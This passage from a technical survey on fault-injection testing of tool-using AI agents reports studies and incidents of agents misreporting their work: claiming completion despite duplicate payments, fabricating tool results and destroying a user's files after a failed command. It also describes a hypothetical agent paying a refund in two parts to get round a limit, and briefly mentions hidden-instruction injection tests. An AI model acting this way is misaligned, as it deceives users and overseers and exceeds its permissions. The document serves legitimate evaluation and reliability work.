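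Retry code is still useful for brief outages, as long as repeating the call is safe, but its position relative to the injector affects what is tested. If the injector sits between the retry code and the tools, the retry code will handle most brief faults, and the test covers the whole agent as customers would use it. Testing the model's own response requires placing the injector between the retry code and the model, or making the faults outlast the retries. The log should include both the faults that the injector triggered and the errors that reached the model.

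## Wrong information that looks right

When a tool returns a wrong answer in the right format, there is no error to trigger retry code, so the agent has to notice the mistake from the content. Agents do this much less reliably than they respond to error messages, although some published figures also count mistakes that the agent may have had no way to detect.

### Making a quiet fault

The injector makes a quiet fault by altering a value in the tool's real result but keeping the type and layout, so a number is replaced with another number and a date with another date. The database stays correct, so the tester can compare the agent's actions with the true record.

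Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, moved a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, made changes that suited particular records, such as moving a return flight to an earlier date. They also had a tool report success without making the change the agent had requested. On an airline booking, these methods could produce the following faults:

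| True record | What the agent reads | What could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fare paid: $200 | Fare paid: $240 | The customer's payment history |
| Out on Tuesday, back on Friday | Out on Tuesday, back on Monday of the same week | The two dates together |
| Two passengers | One passenger | The customer's request to move both of them |
| Paid by credit card | Paid by gift card | The payment reference, if the agent knows how to read it |
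| Flight still on Tuesday | "Success: flight changed to Thursday" | Looking up the booking again |

The first row is the earlier example's stale fare, which is 20% too high. None of the agent's three tools would show that the customer paid $200, so unless she mentions her morning refund, even a perfect agent will overpay her. But anyone who reads the record carefully can see that the return date is wrong, because it falls before her departure.

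Quiet faults therefore range from obvious to undetectable, and a detection rate means little without knowing where in that range the faults were.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services include a file system, a trading platform and a travel agency. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 remained after excluding those in which the agent never called the affected tool.

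Another language model then judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. It was given the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there had been a fault. A person also labelled 92 of the trials and agreed with the judging model on 86% of them.

| What the tool returned | Treated as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% | 88% to 94% |
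| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 46% to 71% |
| A correct result | 26.8% | 18% to 37% |

Agents appeared to report a problem in 58.8% of the trials with quiet faults, but also in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked. The first figure alone may therefore overstate how often they detect quiet faults. An agent that reported problems with 27% of all results at random would score 27% on quiet faults without detecting any. The judge's mistakes can also raise the score in every row, which is another reason to measure how often agents report problems in fault-free trials.

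A rough correction is possible by assuming that agents would have raised the same share of false alarms on faulty results. If *d* is the share of quiet faults they really detected, then

0.588 = 0.268 + (1 − 0.268) × *d*

which gives *d* = 0.44. The same calculation for explicit errors gives 0.88. So agents may have detected fewer than half of the quiet faults, compared with nearly nine in ten of the loud ones.

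The timing of the faults doesn't explain the gap. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same median step, and agents treated 91.6% of the timeouts as a problem. The rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within half a percentage point of each other, even though these errors call for different responses.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did no better than ordinary models. The comparison used one model of each kind from each of three model families. In 450 matched pairs of faulty trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

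This is good evidence against assuming that reasoning makes an agent more careful with its tools, but weaker evidence that reasoning does harm. Only the Qwen3 pair showed a large difference in noticing faults (16.6 points). The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so if an agent noticed a fault but didn't mention it, the judge counted the fault as missed. The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the current best.

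Quiet faults had little effect on the final state of the simulated services. That state matched the result of a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, and two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other only 63.3% of the time. However, Kraishan compared only these states. If the airline's agent reads a wrong departure time and passes it on, the database is still correct, but the customer may miss her flight. A test of quiet faults therefore has to check what the agent tells people as well as what it changes.

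### Whether agents recover

Noticing a fault is only useful if the agent then responds sensibly. The ToolMaze experiments in *When Tools Fail* cover explicit and quiet faults, each either transient or permanent. Each of the benchmark's 400 tasks runs once without a fault and once with each of the four combinations, for 2,000 test cases. Every model gets the same faulty response to the same task.

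An agent recovers if it retries after a transient fault, switches to another tool, or stops when there is no alternative. The average recovery rates for nine models were:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Quiet fault | 28% | 18% |

In the transient column, calling the tool again fixes both kinds of fault, so the drop from 81% to 28% is probably mostly because agents don't realise they should call again. The gap is smaller for permanent faults because agents already handled those badly when the error was explicit.

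In most of these failures, the agent probably had enough evidence to notice the error. ToolMaze's quiet faults include results that break the laws of physics, contradict themselves, answer a different question or leave out required fields. A careful reader could spot many of them without calling another tool.

These rates also come from runs in which the prompt warned the agent that tools might return bad data. On tasks with a transient quiet fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43.25% with the warning and 6.75% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 27.75% with the warning and 5.75% without it.

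Kraishan also prompted one pair of models to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%, which is no real change. The ToolMaze prompt was more specific, telling the agent to check that fields were present and values were reasonable, and to stop and report the problem if no available approach worked. Concrete instructions may help more than a general request to check, but the models and tasks differed too, and ToolMaze's faults were often easier to spot.

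### Replaying a run with one change

An agent can fail a task that contains a quiet fault for reasons unrelated to the fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces this problem by recording every tool response in a fault-free run, then running the task again with the same responses except for one altered response. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the real tool answers it. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios this way, each one passed or failed as it had before.

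They tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105. The weakest, which used Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. Adding up the results for all five agents shows where they struggled:

| Category | Examples | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, permission refused | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Data quality | Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | 95 of 200 (48%) |
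| Security | Hidden instruction, request to send data to an attacker | 184 of 200 (92%) |

Even the best agent passed only 29 of 40 data-quality scenarios, and the weakest passed 13. An airline that tested only for outages and attacks would miss these failures and rate the agents highly.

In one scenario, the user asked for the most recent figure for India's population. The altered response gave the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The response included the year, so the agents could see that the figure was old. Three of the five agents still presented it as current.

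Mazumder and Lia also tried several fixes on the Llama agent. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but its score on outdated data went from 4 to 3. They suggest checking timestamps instead. The airline's harness could, for example, reject a booking record that is older than the customer's last change.

The 48% is only a rough guide to how agents would do elsewhere. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Four of the five agents also used small or old models.

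### Whether the evidence arrived in time

An agent that repeats a false fact may have ignored evidence against it, or may never have seen any. He and colleagues argue that an overall failure rate mixes these two cases. To show that an agent ignored contrary evidence, a tester has to show that the agent received it before first using the false fact.

Suppose the customer asks to move booking QX47 to Thursday. The injector blocks the change, but the tool still reports success. The agent can discover this by looking up the booking, which still shows Tuesday. Three runs could end with the same false statement to the customer:

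| First | Second | Third | What the agent did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool reports success | The agent looks up the booking and gets Tuesday | It tells her she flies on Thursday | It ignored the evidence |
| The tool reports success | The agent tells her she flies on Thursday | It looks up the booking and gets Tuesday | It spoke before checking |
| The tool reports success | The agent tells her she flies on Thursday | The run ends | It never checked |

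Each problem needs a different solution. If the agent speaks too early or never checks, the harness could look up the booking after every change and add the result to the prompt. That would not help an agent that already had the result and ignored it.

He and colleagues define the first use as the first message, tool call or handoff that depends on the fact. They count evidence as contrary only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concerns the same booking and request, and is unaffected by the injected fault. The agent must also know enough to see the contradiction. In the stale-fare example, a list of today's Tuesday fares wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't show what this customer paid.

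They built 120 cases from the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. Before including a case, they confirmed that an agent could obtain the contrary evidence before it needed the fact, using only its normal tools. Five models produced 1,191 runs with faults. The main results for the false report of success, one of the four types of fault, were:

| When the contrary evidence arrived | Runs | Runs in which the agent relied on the false report |
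|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 runs (72%). In 44 of those runs, the agent saw contrary evidence at some point, but the evidence arrived in time in only 17. Counting all 44 would overstate how often agents ignored evidence. The best measure is 17 out of 57, or 30%.

Most of the failures happened because the agent didn't check the report. GPT-5.6 Luna had evidence against the false report in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on it in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw any such evidence in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. The 72% therefore can't show whether DeepSeek V4 Pro would have ignored an unchanged booking if it had looked one up.

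The interface affects whether agents check. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that had prompted agents to read the reservation again. Runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and runs in which the agent relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

Agents don't always use the evidence they have. When He and colleagues moved a return flight to an earlier date, the outbound flight in the same message was enough to expose the mistake, but the agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. When the researchers changed the means of payment, the evidence was again in the same message, and agents relied on the false version in 89 of 150 runs. These are much stronger examples of ignored evidence than most of the false reports of success.

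In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence arrived after the agent first used the false claim, the agent had dropped the claim by the end. This correction helps if the agent only said something wrong to a customer who is still in the conversation, but it helps less if the agent first used the claim to issue a refund, because the money has already gone.

The objection applies to Kraishan's figures too. An agent can detect a fuel level above the tank's capacity, but it may not be able to detect a share price that is 20% too high. Agents may therefore have had no way to notice some of the 41% of quiet faults that they missed. The objection is less serious for ToolMaze and the population question, where the altered result often contained a clue.

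### False reports from other agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents that send each other messages. The airline could have one agent look up bookings and another issue refunds. If the first reads the stale fare and writes "the customer paid $240", the second receives that message instead of the original record. It can't see when the fare was last updated, and if it has no look-up tool, it can't check the amount.

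Testers can create such a report by altering a message as it passes between agents. They can also alter the model's output before the agent uses it, as He and colleagues say *AgentChaos* does. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can inject faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool keeps matching records of runs with and without the fault, so a tester can follow a false claim from one agent to the next.

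*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. To create false content, a smaller model rewrote an agent's output by replacing correct facts with plausible false ones, adding invented reasoning steps, or removing words such as "likely" that expressed doubt.

One of the systems, MetaGPT, writes software by passing work along a line of agents. When messages contained false content, it still solved 45% of the tasks it could normally solve with GPT-5, and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. When Jia and colleagues left the content alone but sent messages repeatedly, back to the sender or to the wrong agents, it kept more than 93% of its successes because ordinary code filtered out the stray messages. Fixed rules can identify a duplicate but usually can't determine whether another agent's claim is true.

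A second system, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables and has one agent judge the answers before accepting them. When Jia and colleagues put errors into a plan, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept 44% to 56%. This suggests a checking step helps, but the two systems did different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much.

Jia and colleagues then instructed Table-Critic's judging agent to accept another agent's work without checking it, and inserted errors into that work. With GPT-5, the system still solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved before. With DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, it still solved 71%, because the judging agent often checked the work despite the instruction. This experiment mainly tests obedience, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-5 can spot an error when it is allowed to check. It does show the danger of telling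 a refund agent to accept whatever the look-up agent reports.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, focuses on faulty messages. The researchers used 100 tasks, three models and three ways of organising the agents. They applied 15,882 faults, including lost, late, outdated, incomplete and corrupted messages, and the task failed in 80.2% of cases.

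A failure counted as silent if the agents neither rejected the message nor stopped. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, and 26.3% when the content was corrupted. It was zero when the message with the evidence for the final decision never arrived or missed its deadline.

Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, because a run could fail when the final answer was right but lacked the required supporting evidence. In one example, a message had lost three evidence fields and the checking agent accepted it anyway. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a silent failure. The rule is reasonable for an airline that needs a record of why it paid a refund, but it makes the failure rates hard to compare with those of tests that score only the answer.

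Success depended heavily on how the agents were organised. In two arrangements, the evidence reached the deciding agent by a single route, and about 3% of the runs with faults succeeded. In the third, which Zhou and colleagues call flat, a second copy went directly to the deciding agent, and 53% succeeded. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat arrangement made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, while switching models did so for at most 4.5%.

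Much of this advantage was built into the test, because the injector altered one copy and left the other intact. When the fault occurred before the copies separated, the flat arrangement did almost no better than the others. In a follow-up where the fault reached every route, none of the 18 runs succeeded. If the look-up agent has read the wrong fare, sending its report twice doesn't help. The refund agent needs an independent source, such as the payment history.

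Getting fresh evidence worked when it was available. In a small follow-up on Reddit tasks, Zhou and colleagues had the system check each piece of evidence and fetch it again if something was missing or inconsistent. This raised the success rate with corrupted messages from 33.3% to 77.8%, the same rate as without faults.

A successful result can also hide the problem. In another follow-up with the flat arrangement, every run with a fault succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The runs still succeeded because of the second copy. If the airline later removed that copy's route to save money, the weakness would reappear, and a test that checked only final results would have given no warning.

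Language-model agents may still cope with false messages better than simpler programs do. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that when some members of a group were unreliable, groups of language-model agents did better than groups of traditional agents. This doesn't show that a language-model agent is reliable enough to pay refunds.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test of the stale fare would need more than an injector that changes $200 to $240:

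1. The tester writes down the false fact, the true one and the evidence that would settle the matter. The airline's agent would need an extra tool, such as one that shows the payment history. A trial run should confirm that the agent can get the evidence before it has to request the refund.
2. The injector changes one value at a fixed point, in the same way for every model. The tester also runs the same tasks without the fault and has the same judge score them. An agent that questions every fare would otherwise get a perfect score.
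3. For each run, the tester records when the false fare arrived, when the agent first used it and when any contrary evidence reached it. The results should show separately how often the agent had the evidence in time, too late or never. If it had the evidence in time in only two runs, the test can't show whether it tends to ignore evidence.
4. The tester checks the refund, the message to the customer and any messages between agents, since the false fare may appear in one and not the others.
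5. People check a sample of the judge's decisions, including runs in which the agent encountered the fault but did not rely on it. He and colleagues gave a language-model judge a description of the fault, and it wrongly reported that the agent had relied on the fault in 16 of 20 such runs. It made the same mistake in only 5 of 32 fault-free runs, so checking it on those alone would have made it look much more accurate.

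Cases where the agent can't discover the truth are still worth running, as long as they don't count against the model. If the agent overpays because it can't access the payment history, the airline learns that it should repair the cache or give the agent another tool.

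## Uncertain writes, retries and half-finished work

An agent can see that a tool call timed out, but it can't tell from the timeout whether the action took place. Suppose the customer's flight has moved to Thursday and the refund tool then times out. She may or may not have received her $60. If the agent retries the refund, she might get the money twice, and if it gives up, she might get nothing.

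### A refund that times out

The request may never have reached the payment service. The service may have paid, with the confirmation lost on its way back. Or the request may still be in progress and go through later. The agent reads the same timeout message in each case. Suppose the airline gives it a fourth tool, which lists the refunds paid on a booking:

| What happened to the refund | The agent retries at once | The agent checks the list, then decides | The agent stops and reports the uncertainty |
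|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | Paid once | Paid once, after a retry | Not paid |
| It ran, but the confirmation was lost | Paid twice | Paid once | Paid once |
| It is still in progress | Paid twice | Paid twice if the agent checks too early | Paid once |

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) compares the same responses for the first two rows. Only checking first gives the right result in both. In one task, the agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment went through but returned a server error. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 looked up its payments, found the $200 and moved on to the next person. In another, it started again without looking and paid the first coworker twice. This emptied the user's balance, so the last payment went on the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven of the task's checks because these covered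 only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

Across 16 models, agents mishandled this kind of error in about half the runs, either by repeating a write that had worked or by not repeating one that had failed. Only 41% of the mishandled runs produced a duplicate effect. In most of the others, the app refused the second request.

The case in the third row is harder. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, in 25,930 runs. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so the grading didn't depend on the agent's report. When only the confirmation was missing, the six leading models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate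 in that case, at 25%.

Many of these agents checked, found nothing and retried before the first request had finished. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a list that updated slowly, and they allowed time for the list to catch up but not for the original request to finish.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent's rule guarantees that the refund is paid within *T* minutes if the first request never ran. The agent must then send a second request within *T* minutes. Now suppose the first request did get through but takes longer than *T* plus the time the list needs to update. During those *T* minutes, the agent sees the same things it would see if the first request had never run, so it sends the second request, and then the first one goes through as well.

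If a harness knows the longest time a request can take, it can wait that long before checking whether an uncertain write went through. When requests always took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. When they took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got 84% right, and the average run lasted 50 simulated minutes.

A list that updates late may be worse than no list. When the leading models had no way to check a write, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could check, they relied on what they found and duplicated 28% to 31% of the writes that were unsafe to repeat.

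### The same key for the same action

An operation is *idempotent* if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a flight to Thursday is idempotent, but paying $60 is not. An *idempotency key* can make the payment safe to repeat:

1. The agent or its harness makes up a unique label for the intended refund, such as `QX47-refund-1`, and sends it with the request.
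2. The payment service stores the label together with the result.
3. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result without paying again. If the first request is still in progress, the service treats the two as one.

With a key, retrying gives the right result in all three rows of the table. The key also covers a case that checking cannot, in which the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees only a success message.

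The service recognises a repeated request by its key. If the agent sends `QX47-refund-1` and then `QX47-refund-1-retry`, the service issues the refund twice and the customer gets $120. Li ran the tests again with services that accepted a key for every write. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When the original request was still in progress, none of the 432 retries that reused its key caused a duplicate. Duplicates did result from 68% of the 56 retries where the first request had no key, and from both retries where the agent had made up a new key.

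Keys also expire. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes a service that keeps them for 24 hours, after which the old key no longer justifies a retry. The paper also reports a test of whether agents can pick the right key when the prompt also contains an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

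In Li's tests, the agent could normally still read its first request in the conversation, but after a crash it may not be able to. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a saved point just before a bank transfer it had already made. The agent made up a new reference number, and the bank accepted the transfer as a new one in all ten trials. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) cite a study called Rubicon in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. In their own small pilot, a model with about 20 billion parameters kept giving new identifiers to actions it had already performed. The harness should therefore create the key when the agent first decides on a refund, and save it before sending the request.

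Another option is to calculate the key from the content of the request, so that identical requests get identical keys. This can block actions the user wants, such as the second payment when an airline owes two passengers on one booking $60 each. Trofimov and Novikov estimated that matching on content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. However, in 30 runs it would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back into a shopping cart after emptying it.

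The tool also has to support idempotency keys, and many tools don't indicate whether they do. Model Context Protocol lets a tool carry a label marking it as idempotent, but the labels have no field for a key. Trofimov and Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined the labels on 98,291 tools. It found no labels on 47% of the tools, excluding those from one publisher that supplied 45% of the total. A tool can still accept a key as an ordinary argument, but it might not require one. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout that requires a key through its web interface but makes it optional when an agent connects through Model Context Protocol.

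Without keys, the automatic retries that fix brief outages become dangerous. In Li's tests, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when the harness silently retried after timeouts and server errors. The harness repeated the action before the model could check whether the first attempt had worked.

### Finding out what happened after a crash

A key prevents a second payment, but after a crash the airline still has to find out whether the first one went through. Xu (2026) separated these two problems in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by building a harness with several safeguards and removing them in turn. The harness records each action in a ledger before sending it and again once the action has finished. After a crash, it compares the ledger with the outside service's records, a step called *reconciliation*.

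Xu caused ten types of fault:

- **Before the action takes effect:** invalid permission, a crash just after the harness records its intention, and a crash just after it marks the action as under way.
- **After the action takes effect:** a lost or late response, a crash before the harness records completion, a failure to save the evidence, and a failure to update the ledger.
- **At other points:** a pause or forced stop, a request delivered twice, and tampering with the saved evidence.

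There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. They used 96 responses that two language models had produced earlier, so they tested the harness and not how a model reacts to a fault. The main results were the same on both systems:

| Version of the harness | Duplicated actions | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 0 of 200 | Recovered in 300 of 300 trials |
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | No recovery procedure |
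| Ledger removed | 0 of 300 | Recovered in 200 of 300 trials |
| Reconciliation removed | 0 of 200 | Outcome still unknown after 100 of 100 crashes |

The last row explains the paper's title. The airline pays the customer her $60 exactly once, but its harness can't confirm the payment. If the harness lists the refund as unpaid, an employee may pay it again by hand, which the key can't prevent.

Xu's follow-up experiment with lost and late responses suggests another safeguard. The simpler versions duplicated every action of two types, but they never duplicated an action that the service would perform only from a particular starting state, because the first request changed that state and the service then rejected the second. The airline could likewise have the payment service pay the $60 only if its records show that the airline still owes it.

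The full harness handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 trials with evidence faults ended unresolved. The results are strong evidence about this harness but weaker evidence about others, because the thousands of trials reused 24 cases and a service that Xu had built for the purpose.

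### Half-finished work

If the refund definitely failed after the flight change succeeded, the task is half finished. A task can also end up half finished when every call succeeds. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* describes an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and then finds that the flight is non-refundable.

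The airline has four main remedies:

| Remedy | In the booking example | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the first step | Move the flight back to Tuesday | The Tuesday seat has gone |
| Compensate with a new action | Give the customer a $60 voucher, if policy permits | The refund went through after all, so she gets both |
| Resume from a checkpoint | Send only the refund, with its original key | The harness lost the key or the record of the flight change |
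| Hand over to a person | Pass on the booking, the key and the status of each step | The status is wrong, or nobody responds |

Resuming is the best choice here because the customer wanted the Thursday flight and now needs only her refund. If the refund tool stays down, the agent should hand the case over. Undoing makes more sense when the first step is useless without the second, as with a hotel booking in a city the traveller can no longer reach.

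Undoing and compensating both require the agent to know what happened. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent that doesn't know whether its action succeeded can repeat the action and duplicate it, assume success and leave it undone, or reverse something that never took place. Some consequences also can't be undone. If a supplier starts work because of an offer, for example, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the work. Where possible, it is safer to ask for a price or place a temporary hold before making any change that is hard to reverse.

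Agents often handle half-finished work badly even when nobody has injected a fault. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents write short programs that perform several actions. When a program fails partway, its earlier actions stand. The researchers examined 200 such failures. In 143 of them, they could confirm from the database that some actions had taken effect and determine what the agent did next. In 30 of those 143, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6% (95% interval, 15.6% to 34.4%).

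Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an action. In four, the agent removed something it should have kept, such as the items the user had already put in a shopping cart. In the other six, it took a new action that was wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. Idempotency keys can't prevent the last two kinds of harm. Most of the confirmed failures came from a shopping app, and many came from older models, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

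### Acting on a write that never happened

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. It then ran a series of commands to move files there, which overwrote all but one of them. This could happen if, because the folder didn't exist, each command renamed its file to the folder's name, replacing the previous file.

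Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) quotes the agent's explanation to Gupta. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", that it had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful, and that the files were now in "an unknown location". If the database's summary is right, the last claim was wrong, because most of the files no longer existed.

Checking that the folder existed before moving anything would have prevented the loss. If the agent had checked after the first move, the damage would have been limited to one renamed file, which is easy to restore. A tester can recreate the situation by blocking the command that creates the folder while reporting that it succeeded, as SSCBench did with changes to bookings. The test should then compare the contents of the files on disk with the originals.

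### Cutting connections and restarting the agent

For the airline's refund, the injector sits between the harness and the tools:

| Test | What the tester does | Correct records afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut before the write | Discard the refund request and return a timeout | One refund, or none and a note that the outcome needs checking |
| Cut after the write | Forward the request, discard the confirmation and return a timeout | One refund |
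| Late write | Return a timeout and forward the request 90 seconds later | One refund |
| Cut between two writes | Let the flight change through, then keep the refund tool down | Thursday flight, no refund, and a note that the airline owes $60 |
| Restart | Stop the harness after the service pays but before the harness saves the result, then start it again | One flight change, one refund, and a ledger that lists both as complete |

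The first three tests need to return exactly the same message, or the agent could learn to tell them apart. They should also be used together, because an agent that always retries at once would pass the first test every time, and one that always assumes success would pass the second. For this reason, Liu and colleagues score the decision separately from its result. If the agent retries without a valid key or proof that the first attempt is over, they count the retry as unjustified even if it causes no duplicate.

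The tester should read the payment service's own records, and only after every delayed request has finished. Li counts each action that took effect, including ones the agent later reversed, because refunding a duplicate charge doesn't change the fact that the customer was charged twice. The test also has to compare a refund's amount, recipient and booking, rather than just check that the refund exists. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) shows that a record can exist while some of its fields are missing.

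The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for these records. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs contained a duplicate. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of those runs, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

One restart test is not enough, because the correct recovery depends on where the harness stopped. The tester should stop the harness after it saves the key, after it sends the request, after the service pays, and after the confirmation arrives but before the harness saves it. The harness can also crash while undoing an earlier step, a case that *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery after faults, lists as not yet studied. The airline can test this case by stopping the harness while it moves a flight back to Tuesday, then checking that the customer has exactly one seat.

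## What agents do when the permitted route is closed

Sometimes an agent can't finish a task as instructed, however often it retries or checks, because a tool has gone, it lacks permission or the data do not exist. Suppose the airline's agent has moved the customer to Thursday and owes her $60. The refund tool refuses any payment over $50, and the airline's policy reserves larger refunds for a supervisor. The agent could respond in several ways:

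| Response | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Safe stop | It tells her that she flies on Thursday and the airline still owes her $60 |
| Permitted alternative | It passes the case to a supervisor, who pays her |
| Endless repetition | It keeps requesting $60 |
| Invented result | It tells her that $60 is on its way |
| Unauthorised action | It pays her $30 twice |

Only the safe stop and the permitted alternative are acceptable.

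### Recognising a dead end

Agents often continue when they should stop. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks from four existing datasets impossible by removing a capability that each task needed. Nine models wrongly continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. Dividing the work among several agents lowered the average from 54.6% to 17.5%. These rates don't distinguish agents that waste time from agents that make up an answer.

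Some agents keep repeating the same action. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, although YouTube dates only from 2005. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the videos by upload date and scrolled endlessly.

When the data an agent needs do not exist, the tool's response can strongly affect whether the agent makes up an answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions they could not answer from the available documents. An ordinary search tool still returned passages, and 65% of the agents' made-up answers copied text from an irrelevant passage. When the tool returned a refusal instead, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%. An instruction in the prompt raised the rate only to 32.3%.

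The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, showed the opposite pattern, declining 17.3% of the time with the instruction but only 3.2% with the tool's refusal. An error message that stops one model therefore may not stop a more capable one.

### Invented results

An agent *fabricates* a result when it reports one it never obtained. In an honest error, the agent misreads real evidence or believes false data from a tool. If the airline's agent looks up the wrong booking and reports that booking's fare, it has made an honest error, but if it reports a fare without looking anything up, it has fabricated the fare, even if the guess is right.

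In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) separated these cases with a program that compares an agent's answer with its tool calls. The program assigns different codes to fabrication, wrong parameters and wrong values in the answer. Gurram applied it to agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools.

Gurram compared all 13 models using a simpler rule for detecting fabricated tool results. The share of runs it flagged ranged from 0% (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) to 42.5% (Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B). The true rates are probably higher, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. Most of the models are now old.

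Much of this fabrication came from the harness. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model completed no tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could respond. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its native tool-call format. A harness that ran the tool first and discarded the premature answer should prevent many of these fabrications. Gurram also ran 80 other tasks on four OpenAI models and found similar overall fabrication rates with simulated tools (13.8%) and real ones (11.6%).

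Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, found much less fabrication, partly because of a narrower definition. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 of them the agent needs a tool, which returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember. The other 250 are controls that the agent should answer without a tool. Across 19 models, the results were:

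| Category | What the agent did | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | Did not call a tool it needed | 11.8% to 28.5% |
| Result-Ignore | Called the tool but did not use the result | 0.7% to 30.4% |
| Output-Fabrication | Called the tool, then added invented details | 0.1% to 2.4% |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Called a tool on a control task | 0% to 98.4% |

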